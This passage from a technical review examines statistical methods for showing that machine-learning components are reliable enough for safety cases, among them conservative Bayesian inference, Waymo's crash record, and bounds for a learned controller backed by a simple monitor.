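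If the test set follows the operational profile, its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so the two columns should roughly agree. For the artificial points, the most likely cause of the gap is the labelling of empty cells. If the network misclassifies 90% of a cell, its own majority vote gives the cell the wrong label, and the model calculates an error rate of 10%. This fits the table, where the gap is widest for the sparse data, which should leave more cells empty, and narrowest for the dense data. For MNIST, the double weighting may be partly responsible. The sample of 70,000 pictures is also as large as the whole collection, which suggests that it included the 60,000 pictures used for training.

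The confidence bounds don't reveal any of this. In the main example with points, the upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the mean of 0.4891%, although the ordinary test gave 1.8%. (The published table labels 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound follows only if that figure is the standard deviation. If it were the variance, the bound would be about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.)

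The results also depend heavily on how the team sets up the model. An earlier version in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divided the compressed space into cells and examined the most probable ones. For an MNIST classifier with the same training and test errors, it gave a pmi of 3.65%, 77 times the later estimate. For CIFAR-10, the earlier figure was 23.4%.

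An assessor who had to choose a number for the MNIST classifier should therefore use the ordinary test result, 235 errors in 10,000 pictures. The comparison between training methods is more believable, because many of the same biases affect both networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but reduced the estimated pmi by more than two thirds. This is plausible if the robot's camera is noisy, but not if its pictures are as clean as the test set.

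### From the classifier to the robot

The team connects the pmi to the safety of a whole system with a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine into a system failure. Its main case is an underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment and then docks by itself.

The engineers first look for hazards by asking what would happen if each data flow arrived too late, carried a wrong value or carried none. For example, if the object detector sends a wrong classification to the path planner, the robot may navigate erratically and come too close to a pipe. They turn such chains of events into branches of the fault tree. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the failure above, while an AND gate requires all of them. The engineers can then work down from a tolerable probability of system failure to a limit on each component's failure probability.

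Suppose the robot may lose its safe distance on at most one approach in 1,000. This happens if the thrusters fail, with a probability of 0.0002, or if the classifier mistakes the pipe for something else and a sonar backup also misses it. If the sonar misses one pipe in 50 and all failures are independent, the limit p for the classifier follows from

0.0002 + 0.02p ≤ 0.001,

which gives p ≤ 0.04. A plain test of 74 representative approaches without an error would support that figure at 95% confidence. If the sonar always fails when the classifier does, perhaps because silt defeats both, p can be no more than 0.0008, which takes about 3,700 approaches.

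These numbers are invented, because Dong and colleagues set no numerical target for their robot. They suggest using the average performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but note that data on it may be lacking and urge the industry to start collecting it.

In the team's safety case template, written in CAE, the claim about the pmi is one part of a larger argument. Qualitative safety requirements have their own branch. Each assumption of the model, such as that the data represent the profile, becomes a side-claim that needs its own support, much of which has to be process evidence. The team leaves developer competence and code quality to conventional methods.

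The template divides object detection into classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it, but develops the argument only for classification. Only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise counts as an input. This is sensible because it brings each input closer to being an independent demand.

### The robot experiments

The team simulated a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and sonar. They trained a YOLO detector to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage, using pictures taken in a large simulated pool. They ran the test missions in a simulated copy of the laboratory's wave tank. To apply the model, the team compressed each picture from 196,608 numbers to eight and discarded pictures that showed more than one object.

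Adversarial training reduced the detector's estimated pmi but also made it less accurate in ordinary tests. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its precision on the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71. A robot that must dock itself might perform worse with the lower-pmi detector.

The team also tested a real ground vehicle, a Jackal, that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the mAP from 0.99 to 0.80, and the precision on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can make the classifier less reliable overall.

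These experiments show that engineers can carry out the calculation for a working detector, but not that the estimated pmi is correct, because the team did not compare it with the error rate on later missions.

The closest thing to such a check used CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. CORONET takes only 11 inputs, and the model's estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 plain random samples. This agreement supports the sampling method when there are few dimensions, but it does not test the profile or the labels for images.

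### What the estimate depends on

Dong and colleagues discuss most of the model's weaknesses openly.

Estimating the profile, a density over images, is hard, and hardest for rare inputs, which may cause most of the errors. Zhao and colleagues reply that the data need no labels, so operators can collect them from earlier missions or simulations and adjust them with expert advice. They also considered examining only the most probable cells and assuming an error rate of 1 for the rest. But if the examined cells cover 99% of the profile, the rest add 0.01 to the pmi, so the estimate can't fall below 0.01 even for a perfect classifier. Giving the remaining cells the average error rate of the examined ones avoids this, but it assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

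The team bases the size of the cells on the distance between the closest pair of data points with different labels. More data can shrink this distance but never increase it, and a single mislabelled near-duplicate could reduce it almost to zero. The choice of size matters because CORONET's estimated pmi rose as the regions grew. The proposed remedy is to keep checking the distance as labelled data accumulate and to redraw the cells if it changes significantly.

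The model treats all inputs in a cell as equally likely, so its test pictures contain random pixel noise. Real pictures of the same pipe, however, differ because of light, silt and viewing angle. Engineers can substitute a more realistic distribution if they have evidence for one.

**Labels.** The majority vote works only if the network does better than random guessing in every cell. The team calls this a strong assumption and suggests asking people to label regions where the network performs very badly, but those regions are hard to find without labels.

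**Drift.** The operator can update the profile continuously during use and add a detector for sudden changes. Updating the profile corrects the weights, but the old cells may be of little use for a kind of object that no earlier picture showed. After retraining, every error rate has to be measured again, though mostly by computer.

The failure-free test rule is arguably as rigorous as the cell model and makes weaker assumptions, though Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning does both. The rule requires a representative sample and correct labels, but no assumptions about distances between pictures or noise within cells. However, it needs many labels, about 3,000 for a pmi of 10⁻³. The cell model is attractive because it replaces much of that labelling with computation, but on the published results it is not yet accurate enough for a safety case.

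### Giving credit for warnings

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, start from an ordinary test and adjust the result for what happens in use. Their paper, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, uses the example of a car that must recognise stop signs on public roads in Germany. The detector may miss a sign without warning the car at most 0.2% of the time, at 99.99% confidence. If nothing else could go wrong, fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 pictures of stop signs would be enough to meet this target.

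The table adds one consideration at a time. The last column gives the miss rate that the test must rule out for the whole argument to reach 0.2%.

| Consideration added | Assumed figure | Miss rate the test must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20% |
| Use outside the intended conditions, with every such case counted as a failure | 0.05% of cases | 0.15% |
| A run-time check that warns the car of possible misses | Catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
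| A GPS check that the car is in Germany | Catches 49.5% of out-of-scope cases | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels in the test data | 0.1% of pictures | 0.15% |

The 30% is cautious. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 43%, but a sample this small supports only 30% at the required confidence. The credit also depends on the car responding safely to a warning, perhaps by slowing down or handing control to the driver.

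Even a few label errors make the test much stricter, because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one hides a real miss. Without the other adjustments, wrong labels on 0.1% of the pictures reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. If the labels can't be improved, testing alone can't support a miss rate below 0.1%, no matter how many pictures the testers use.

The framework also separates the two kinds of evidence. One branch of the safety case supports the claim that the developers avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable, and the other supports the claim that the component meets its numerical target. The component must be built well to reach the target, but the quality of its construction is not used to calculate the figure, which is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's view of process evidence.

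The weakest number is the share of use outside the intended conditions, which comes partly from expert judgement, so the 99.99% is not purely statistical. The researchers recommend learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but they doubt that the reliability figure should count the detectors' benefit, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. In 2022 the framework had only this worked example, and the researchers planned real applications next.

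### Estimating performance by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum as the cell model, but its regions are situations people can name, such as fog at dawn. For each situation, the method counts a component's successes and failures in tests or in shadow mode, where the component runs without controlling anything. It weights the results by how often each situation occurs.

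Each estimate has an uncertainty of 2/(N + 2), where N is the number of observations, so the uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the system can't identify its situation with certainty, it divides the evidence among the possible ones. For example, if it gives rain a probability of 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

The researchers first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the true values over 5,000 cycles. They then applied the method to a YOLO detector and a large set of driving images.

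| Situation | People in the pictures | People detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the poor performance in fog. Herd and colleagues recommend either collecting more data for fog at dawn and dusk or not using the detector in those conditions. Even with only 22 cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45% if the cases are independent, which is well below the pooled rate.

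Combining the situations into one overall estimate again gives 65%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

When a situation has few examples, the estimate depends noticeably on the assumed starting value. Changing that value from 10% to 90% moves the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 22% to 28%, but barely changes the estimate for clear days. The collection contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the method estimates a detection rate of 33% from that single failure. The uncertainty of this estimate is 0.67, so a safety case should not rely on it.

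Named situations avoid several problems of the cell model. Operators can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, and people label the test pictures, so the labels don't depend on the network being tested. But a situation may still mix easy and hard cases, such as pedestrians in bright and dark clothing. Dividing situations more finely soon leaves too little data for each one, since 20 yes-or-no conditions produce over a million situations.

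*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies similar weighting to language models. It groups tasks into domains such as law and coding, divides coding into Python and C++, and weights the results by what a given user asks for. Results for one programming language also inform the estimate for the other. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

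A related problem is that CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimates can become overconfident if the detector's performance changes. It also cannot account for situations that the engineers did not define. So far, Herd and colleagues have applied it only to single components, and they leave chains of components, such as a detector that feeds a path planner, to future work.

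## Driverless cars: adding road miles to prior confidence

Herd and colleagues' estimates for rare situations depended noticeably on the starting value they assumed. Fatal crashes are rarer still, so the starting belief matters even more when assessors use road tests to argue that a driverless car is safe. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) makes this belief explicit. The assessor uses development evidence to justify a limited belief about the failure probability, then updates it with test results. Where the stated belief leaves something open, CBI assumes the worst case. Bishop and colleagues introduced CBI in 2011, and its early applications were to conventional software such as nuclear protection systems.

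### How the method combines the two kinds of evidence

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of the pfd. Assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify so much detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the details they invent can decide the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor names an engineering goal ε and states a confidence θ that the system meets it:

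P(pfd ≤ ε) = θ.

Infinitely many priors fit this statement. CBI uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests.

Suppose the system handles n demands without a failure, and the claim is that its pfd is at most p*, where p* is larger than ε. If the pfd is x, the probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. We can then work out the least favourable prior as follows.

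- The probability θ belongs somewhere between 0 and ε. The clean run is least likely for the worst system in this range, so all of θ goes at ε.
- The remaining 1 − θ belongs above ε. Any of it between ε and p* would support the claim, so none goes there. Above p*, the systems most likely to pass by luck are those that only just miss the target, so all of it goes just above p*.

By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after the tests is

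θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p*)].

The chemical plant's pressure trip has a goal of 10⁻⁴, a claim of 10⁻³ and a required confidence of 95%. The classical rule requires 2,995 failure-free tests.

| Prior confidence θ | Odds before testing | Factor by which the tests must raise the odds | Failure-free tests needed |
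|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 830 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 to 1 | 8.1 | about 2,330 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 19 | about 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 171 | about 5,710 |

In this example, prior confidence reduces the testing needed only if θ is above about 0.56. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so an assessor who starts at even odds needs tests strong enough to multiply the odds by 19. The classical rule requires a run that an unacceptable system would pass at most one time in 20, which takes nearly the same amount of testing. CBI needs slightly more because a trip that only just meets the goal of 10⁻⁴ has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands.

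Unlike the classical rule, CBI also gives a probability that this particular trip meets the bound.

The goal must also be much stricter than the claim. With θ = 0.9, the number of tests rises to about 1,490 for a goal of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and to about 7,500 for a goal of 9 × 10⁻⁴. If the claim is stricter than the goal, no amount of failure-free testing is enough, because the assessor's statement would still hold if every good system were exactly at ε, which would violate the claim.

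### The driverless-car study

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical rule, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

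Zhao and colleagues apply CBI to the same question, treating each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of a fatal crash. They set the engineering goal at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers. They also assume the probability cannot be lower than 10⁻¹⁵, since a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect.

With θ = 0.9, the cars need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the classical figure, and with θ = 0.1 they need 476 million. For θ = 0.5, the same formula gives about 273 million, almost exactly the classical figure.

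The method looks more practical for vehicles with looser targets, such as farm vehicles in restricted areas. For a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a claim of 10⁻³, the values used for the pressure trip, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough if θ is 0.9.

CBI gives much less favourable results once a fatality occurs. The table compares CBI with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely before testing and gives nearly the same answer as the classical rule.

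| Deaths observed | Claimed bound per mile | Miles needed, uniform prior | Miles needed, CBI with θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

(For the case with 43 deaths, the study also quotes 4.97 billion miles from Kalra and Paddock. That figure appears to support an easier claim, that cars with a true rate 20% below the human one are better than human drivers.)

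The large CBI figures come mostly from the assumed minimum of 10⁻¹⁵. After a death, the least favourable prior moves θ from the engineering goal down to this minimum. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the car is good. If a company's cars drove 69 million miles without a death and then one occurred, they would need about 1.5 billion more miles, by the study's formula, to restore 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. With a minimum of 10⁻¹² they would need about 850 million, and with a minimum of zero no number of miles would be enough.

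The minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ seems much too low. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so it would mean one unavoidable death nationwide about every 300 years. With a more realistic minimum, the method would require fewer miles after a death, though still more than the classical rule in these examples.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against using the same pessimistic prior for every question, because the prior that minimises confidence in a bound can be optimistic when an assessor uses it to calculate the expected failure rate. They caution against extrapolating the falling rate of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the car. Safety drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less alert as the car improves. And a downward trend can't show that the latest software update was an improvement.

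*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method among its approaches for testing driverless cars and notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

### A new version or a new city

An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), assumed that neither the car nor its surroundings change. The 2020 study adds a theorem for a company that tests version A of its software and then releases version B. The assessor states a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The same mathematics applies if A and B are two cities.

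Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence φ that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | about 19 million |
| 0.8 | about 170 million |

With φ = 0.8, version B needs more miles than version A did, even though A's record counts as evidence for B. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal but has stated no such confidence for B. An assessor who can justify a separate θ for B should include it.

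A very long clean record for A can even make B harder to approve. The record is evidence that A is exceptionally safe, but it does little to rule out that B is worse than A and misses the target. For φ = 0.8, B therefore needs fewer miles at first as A's record grows, then more.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest finding what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. The assessor should reduce this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it after failure-free simulation.

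The rule of Littlewood and Strigini described earlier gives some idea of how much history this takes. An observer with no prior opinion needs eight successes out of eight to expect another with probability 0.9. For the pressure trip, that means showing that eight similar trips each met 10⁻⁴, with about 30,000 failure-free tests each. For a car with a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, showing that just one predecessor met the goal would take more than 27 billion miles without a death. Nobody has such a record, so θ for a car must rest mainly on arguments about its design.

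Zhao and colleagues place most of their hope in safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. Such a subsystem might only have to bring the car to a safe stop, which would make it simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that researchers still need to investigate how anyone could support beliefs strong enough for the reliability now wanted from driverless cars.

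In practice an expert would probably have to supply θ. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal methods of eliciting it. For example, an interviewer describes possible successes and failures and asks how much each would surprise the expert, given the development evidence. These methods make the judgement easier to audit and less prone to bias, but they don't produce a single correct θ. If several values are defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. For the pressure trip, reducing θ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the number of tests from 830 to about 1,730.

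So CBI shows exactly what a theory linking development techniques to failure probabilities would have to provide, and how much testing it would save, but it doesn't supply that theory. Nobody has one, as the section on the UK nuclear rule explains.

### Prior confidence for a neural network

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, try to derive the prior from the stages of a network's development. They consider networks that do not change in service. They measure reliability by the generalisation error, which is another name for the previous section's probability of misclassification per input (pmi), and divide it into three parts.

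- The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for example because people disagree about the correct label. The team estimates it while planning the project and collecting data.
- The approximation error is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network that the chosen architecture allows. The team reduces it by choosing a better architecture.
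- The estimation error is the gap between that best network and the one that training produced. The team reduces it by training the network better.

In this framework, good development aims to reduce the last two errors to zero. This is like trying to write fault-free software, except that the ideal network still fails at the Bayes rate. The division shows which activity should reduce which error, but not by how much. Zhao, Banks and colleagues call estimating the size of the reduction an open challenge, and expect it to require expert judgement and records of similar networks.

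Proofs of robustness are one way to put a number on prior confidence. Suppose a tool proves that a network gives the same label throughout a small region around each of many known inputs, and that these regions contain 99.9% of the inputs the network will meet. If that label is correct everywhere in each region, the network's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³. But the tool might have a bug, or a region might contain inputs with different correct labels. An assessor who is 90% sure that neither is the case can be 90% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ (ε = 10⁻³, θ = 0.9). The assessor would then need 83 failure-free tests to claim a pfd of at most 10⁻² at 95% confidence, compared with 299 under the classical rule.

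The published illustration uses inputs spread evenly along a line. It's hard to see how this could work for camera images, because a new photograph almost never falls inside the tiny region around an old one. The proven regions would contain almost no future inputs, ε would be close to 1, and the prior statement would be useless. The framework also had no case study when it was published. It is more convincing as a way to structure the argument than as a way to obtain θ.

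### When one mistake affects both kinds of evidence

The CBI formula multiplies the odds from development by the strength of the tests. This is valid only if, for a system with a given pfd, the development evidence gives no further information about how the tests will turn out. A mistake shared by development and testing violates this condition. If a simulator leaves out glare from a low sun, engineers who use it to develop a car may not notice that glare blinds the camera, and testers who use the same simulator won't notice either.

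In the pressure trip example with θ = 0.9, suppose there is a 2% chance that the tests would miss every failure. If this chance is independent of the trip's quality, the number of tests needed rises only from 830 to about 860. But suppose that whatever made a trip unreliable had a 50% chance of also making the tests miss every failure. Then 5 percentage points of the assessor's 10% doubt would remain after any number of clean tests, and confidence could never exceed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 94.7%, which is below the required 95%.

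Correlation between the tests themselves causes a similar problem. Zhao, Banks and colleagues believed that its effect is negligible when failures are rare or absent, but said this needed further study. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that the effect can be very large. In their model, a failure on one test can make a failure on the next more likely. The assessor states a probability d that the tests are positively correlated in this way.

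If θ is the confidence that the system is perfect, then endless failure-free testing raises the assessor's confidence only to

θ / [θ + (1 − p*)d].

With θ = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the limit is again 94.7%. The worst case is now a system whose tests all pass or all fail together, so thousands of successes give no more evidence than one.

If the system can't be perfect, as is normal for machine learning, confidence first rises as the run without failures gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. Even a system that meets its goal should fail at some point, so an extremely long run without failures is better evidence that something is wrong with the tests than that the system is good.

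The effect can appear at realistic numbers of tests. In one example with a goal of 10⁻⁵, 100,000 failure-free tests support an upper bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the pfd at 99% confidence if the tests are certain to be independent. With 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to 0.1, which is more than 2,000 times weaker.

A few failures can help here, because they rule out the possibility that the tests can never fail. In Salako and Zhao's driverless car example, confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although this takes many more miles.

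These are worst-case results, and most test programmes are probably not so badly flawed. But the assessor has to show that the programme in question is not, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. This requires separate evidence, for example from planting known faults and checking that the tests detect them.

### Changing roads and different kinds of failure

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that CBI treats every mile alike. For example, a car may drive most of its test miles on quiet motorways and then operate in busy cities. Popov instead proposes a weighted sum over driving conditions, much like the one CUBICS uses for situations.

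In an invented example with five driving conditions, a fleet drives 500 miles without an accident. The estimated probability of an accident falls in every condition, yet the overall estimate rises from about 0.23% to 0.25% per mile. This happens because the fleet met the most dangerous condition far more often than expected, which raises that condition's estimated share of future driving from 10% to 23%. A model that counts only total miles and accidents would lower the overall estimate instead.

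The example depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future use. If the company deliberately sent its cars into dangerous conditions, the share of test miles driven in those conditions doesn't indicate how often customers will meet them. If the original shares are kept fixed, the overall estimate falls to about 0.20%. The assessor needs to know where the miles were driven, as Popov rightly says, and also why the company drove them there.

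Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only among priors that use the same evidence and the same statistical model. An analysis that includes road conditions can reach a more pessimistic result without contradicting that guarantee. They demonstrate the same problem with a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

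If the monitor has made no errors, it doesn't matter whether the assessor distinguishes the two kinds of error, and the earlier formula still applies. After a single error, an assessor who knows only that an error occurred can regain confidence if the monitor then runs without errors, but one who knows it was a false alarm may never regain it unless there is evidence that even a good monitor sometimes raises false alarms. Without such evidence, under the least favourable prior, good monitors never raise false alarms, so this one must be bad.

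Salako and Muhammad avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of error. In one case, after about 9 × 10¹¹ error-free decisions and one error, the monitor needs roughly 10¹³ further error-free decisions, about a thousand times more than if the assessor ignores the kind of error. When the assessor can't tell from the records which kind occurred, they advise calculating the confidence for each possibility and using the lowest. Their results apply only between significant software updates, unless the assessor extends the model to allow for change.

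Engineers can rely less on mileage by testing selected traffic situations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as more efficient than accumulating miles, but argues that it needs better statistical grounds for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust a simulator.

### What Waymo's record can support

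When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million driverless miles was hypothetical. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
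|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong, with so much data that the choice of prior hardly matters. The percentages imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo increases the human figure because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without this adjustment.

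An independent study of an earlier period supports the same conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall than for human drivers, though in Austin Waymo's rate was higher.

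The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, their mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With one death, the classical rule would require about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation.

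The fleet's software also changed over the years covered by the record. Waymo has issued several software recalls, including in 2024 and 2025. The current cars could have a specific defect despite a good average over 271 million miles, and any fix to the driving software creates a version with no miles of its own. Waymo describes the crash data as retrospective validation and says it judges the system's readiness through its safety case.

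The fleet's growth makes it easier to assess a single version. Quartz reports a total of over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the second quarter. In one month, a version used by the whole fleet would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's current rate, versus about 64 at the human rate. The company could therefore detect a large increase in injury crashes within weeks. Assessing deaths would take longer. The version would have to run unchanged and without a death for four months to reach the 69 million miles that CBI requires with θ = 0.9, and for 16 months to reach 275 million.

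To use the older miles as well, the company has to argue that each update did not make the car worse. If it is 99% sure of this for each of ten updates, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 90% sure that none of the ten made the car worse.

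## A learned component with a simple monitor

In their driverless-car study, Zhao and colleagues placed most of their hope in simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. In a common design, a learned component performs the task while a separate, much simpler monitor watches for unsafe behaviour and intervenes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. AI flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system checks its position against the boundary, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays.

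Suppose the learned pilot completes 299 representative test flights without straying. If each flight counts as one demand, this supports a pfd of 10⁻² at 95% confidence. The testers must count any flight on which the monitor steps in as a failure of the learned pilot. Suppose also that an assessor studies the monitor's design and proofs and judges that there is a 1% chance it contains a fault that could ever let the aircraft escape. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proved in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the chance of both failing on a flight is at most the product of the two figures, 10⁻⁴. Supporting 10⁻⁴ by testing alone would take about 30,000 flights.

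### Why these two numbers can be multiplied

Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. A perfect monitor may still have harmless bugs, such as a misspelt log message.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain this kind of model with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (2017). Each ball in the first urn is a flight the aircraft might make, and it is black if the learned pilot fails on that flight. A draw is black with probability p_A, the pilot's pfd. Each ball in the second urn is a monitor that a comparable team might have built for this job by the same process, and it is black if the monitor is imperfect. Building the monitor amounts to drawing one ball from this urn, which is black with probability p_B. The proof then takes four steps.

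1. The aircraft escapes only if the pilot and the monitor both fail. A perfect monitor never fails, so an escape requires a pilot failure and an imperfect monitor.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, that it fails on every flight on which the pilot fails. The chance of an escape is then at most P(pilot fails and monitor is imperfect).
3. This equals P(pilot fails, given an imperfect monitor) × p_B.
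4. Whether the monitor is imperfect was settled before the flight and has no bearing on which flight comes up. The first factor is therefore just p_A, and the bound is p_A × p_B.

The proof requires only that, for known values of p_A and p_B, the events "the pilot fails on this flight" and "the monitor is imperfect" are independent. The pilot's failures don't have to be independent of the monitor's failures, because Step 2 already assumes that an imperfect monitor is no help.

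Multiplying two failure probabilities has no such justification. Suppose 2% of demands are hard, and each of two ordinary programs fails on half of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each program has a pfd of 10⁻², but even if chance alone decides which hard demands each one fails, both fail on a quarter of them. The pair's pfd is 5 × 10⁻³, 50 times the product. In general, the pair's pfd is

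pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ is a program's chance of failing on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far the two programs find the same demands hard. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that the direction of the error depends on the design. If every component has to work, positively related failures make simple multiplication too pessimistic. If one component backs up another, they make it too optimistic.

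The result also avoids Littlewood and Strigini's objection that process evidence can't bound how often an imperfect program fails, because it doesn't need that bound for the monitor. Even if the monitor is useless, the tested pfd of the learned pilot limits how often the aircraft escapes.

The 10⁻⁴ figure is an average over the monitors the team might have built. If the actual monitor is perfect, the aircraft never escapes; if it is imperfect, the aircraft may escape on one flight in 100. Over 1,000 flights, the chance of at least one escape is no more than about 1%, compared with nearly 10% for an ordinary system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. But if every aircraft in a fleet carries the same monitor, one mistake in it leaves them all unprotected.

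For a system that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace the pfd with a failure rate. If a learned controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the combined system's dangerous failure rate is at most once in 10 million hours, plus an allowance for anything the two share, such as sensors.

### Shared causes

The proof treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor can only have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the learned pilot strays during a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the airspace rules, which would make the monitor more doubtful too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from causes common to both channels, like a misread requirement or a shared mechanism. They give these causes a probability C of their own and assume that a shared cause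 always defeats both channels. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

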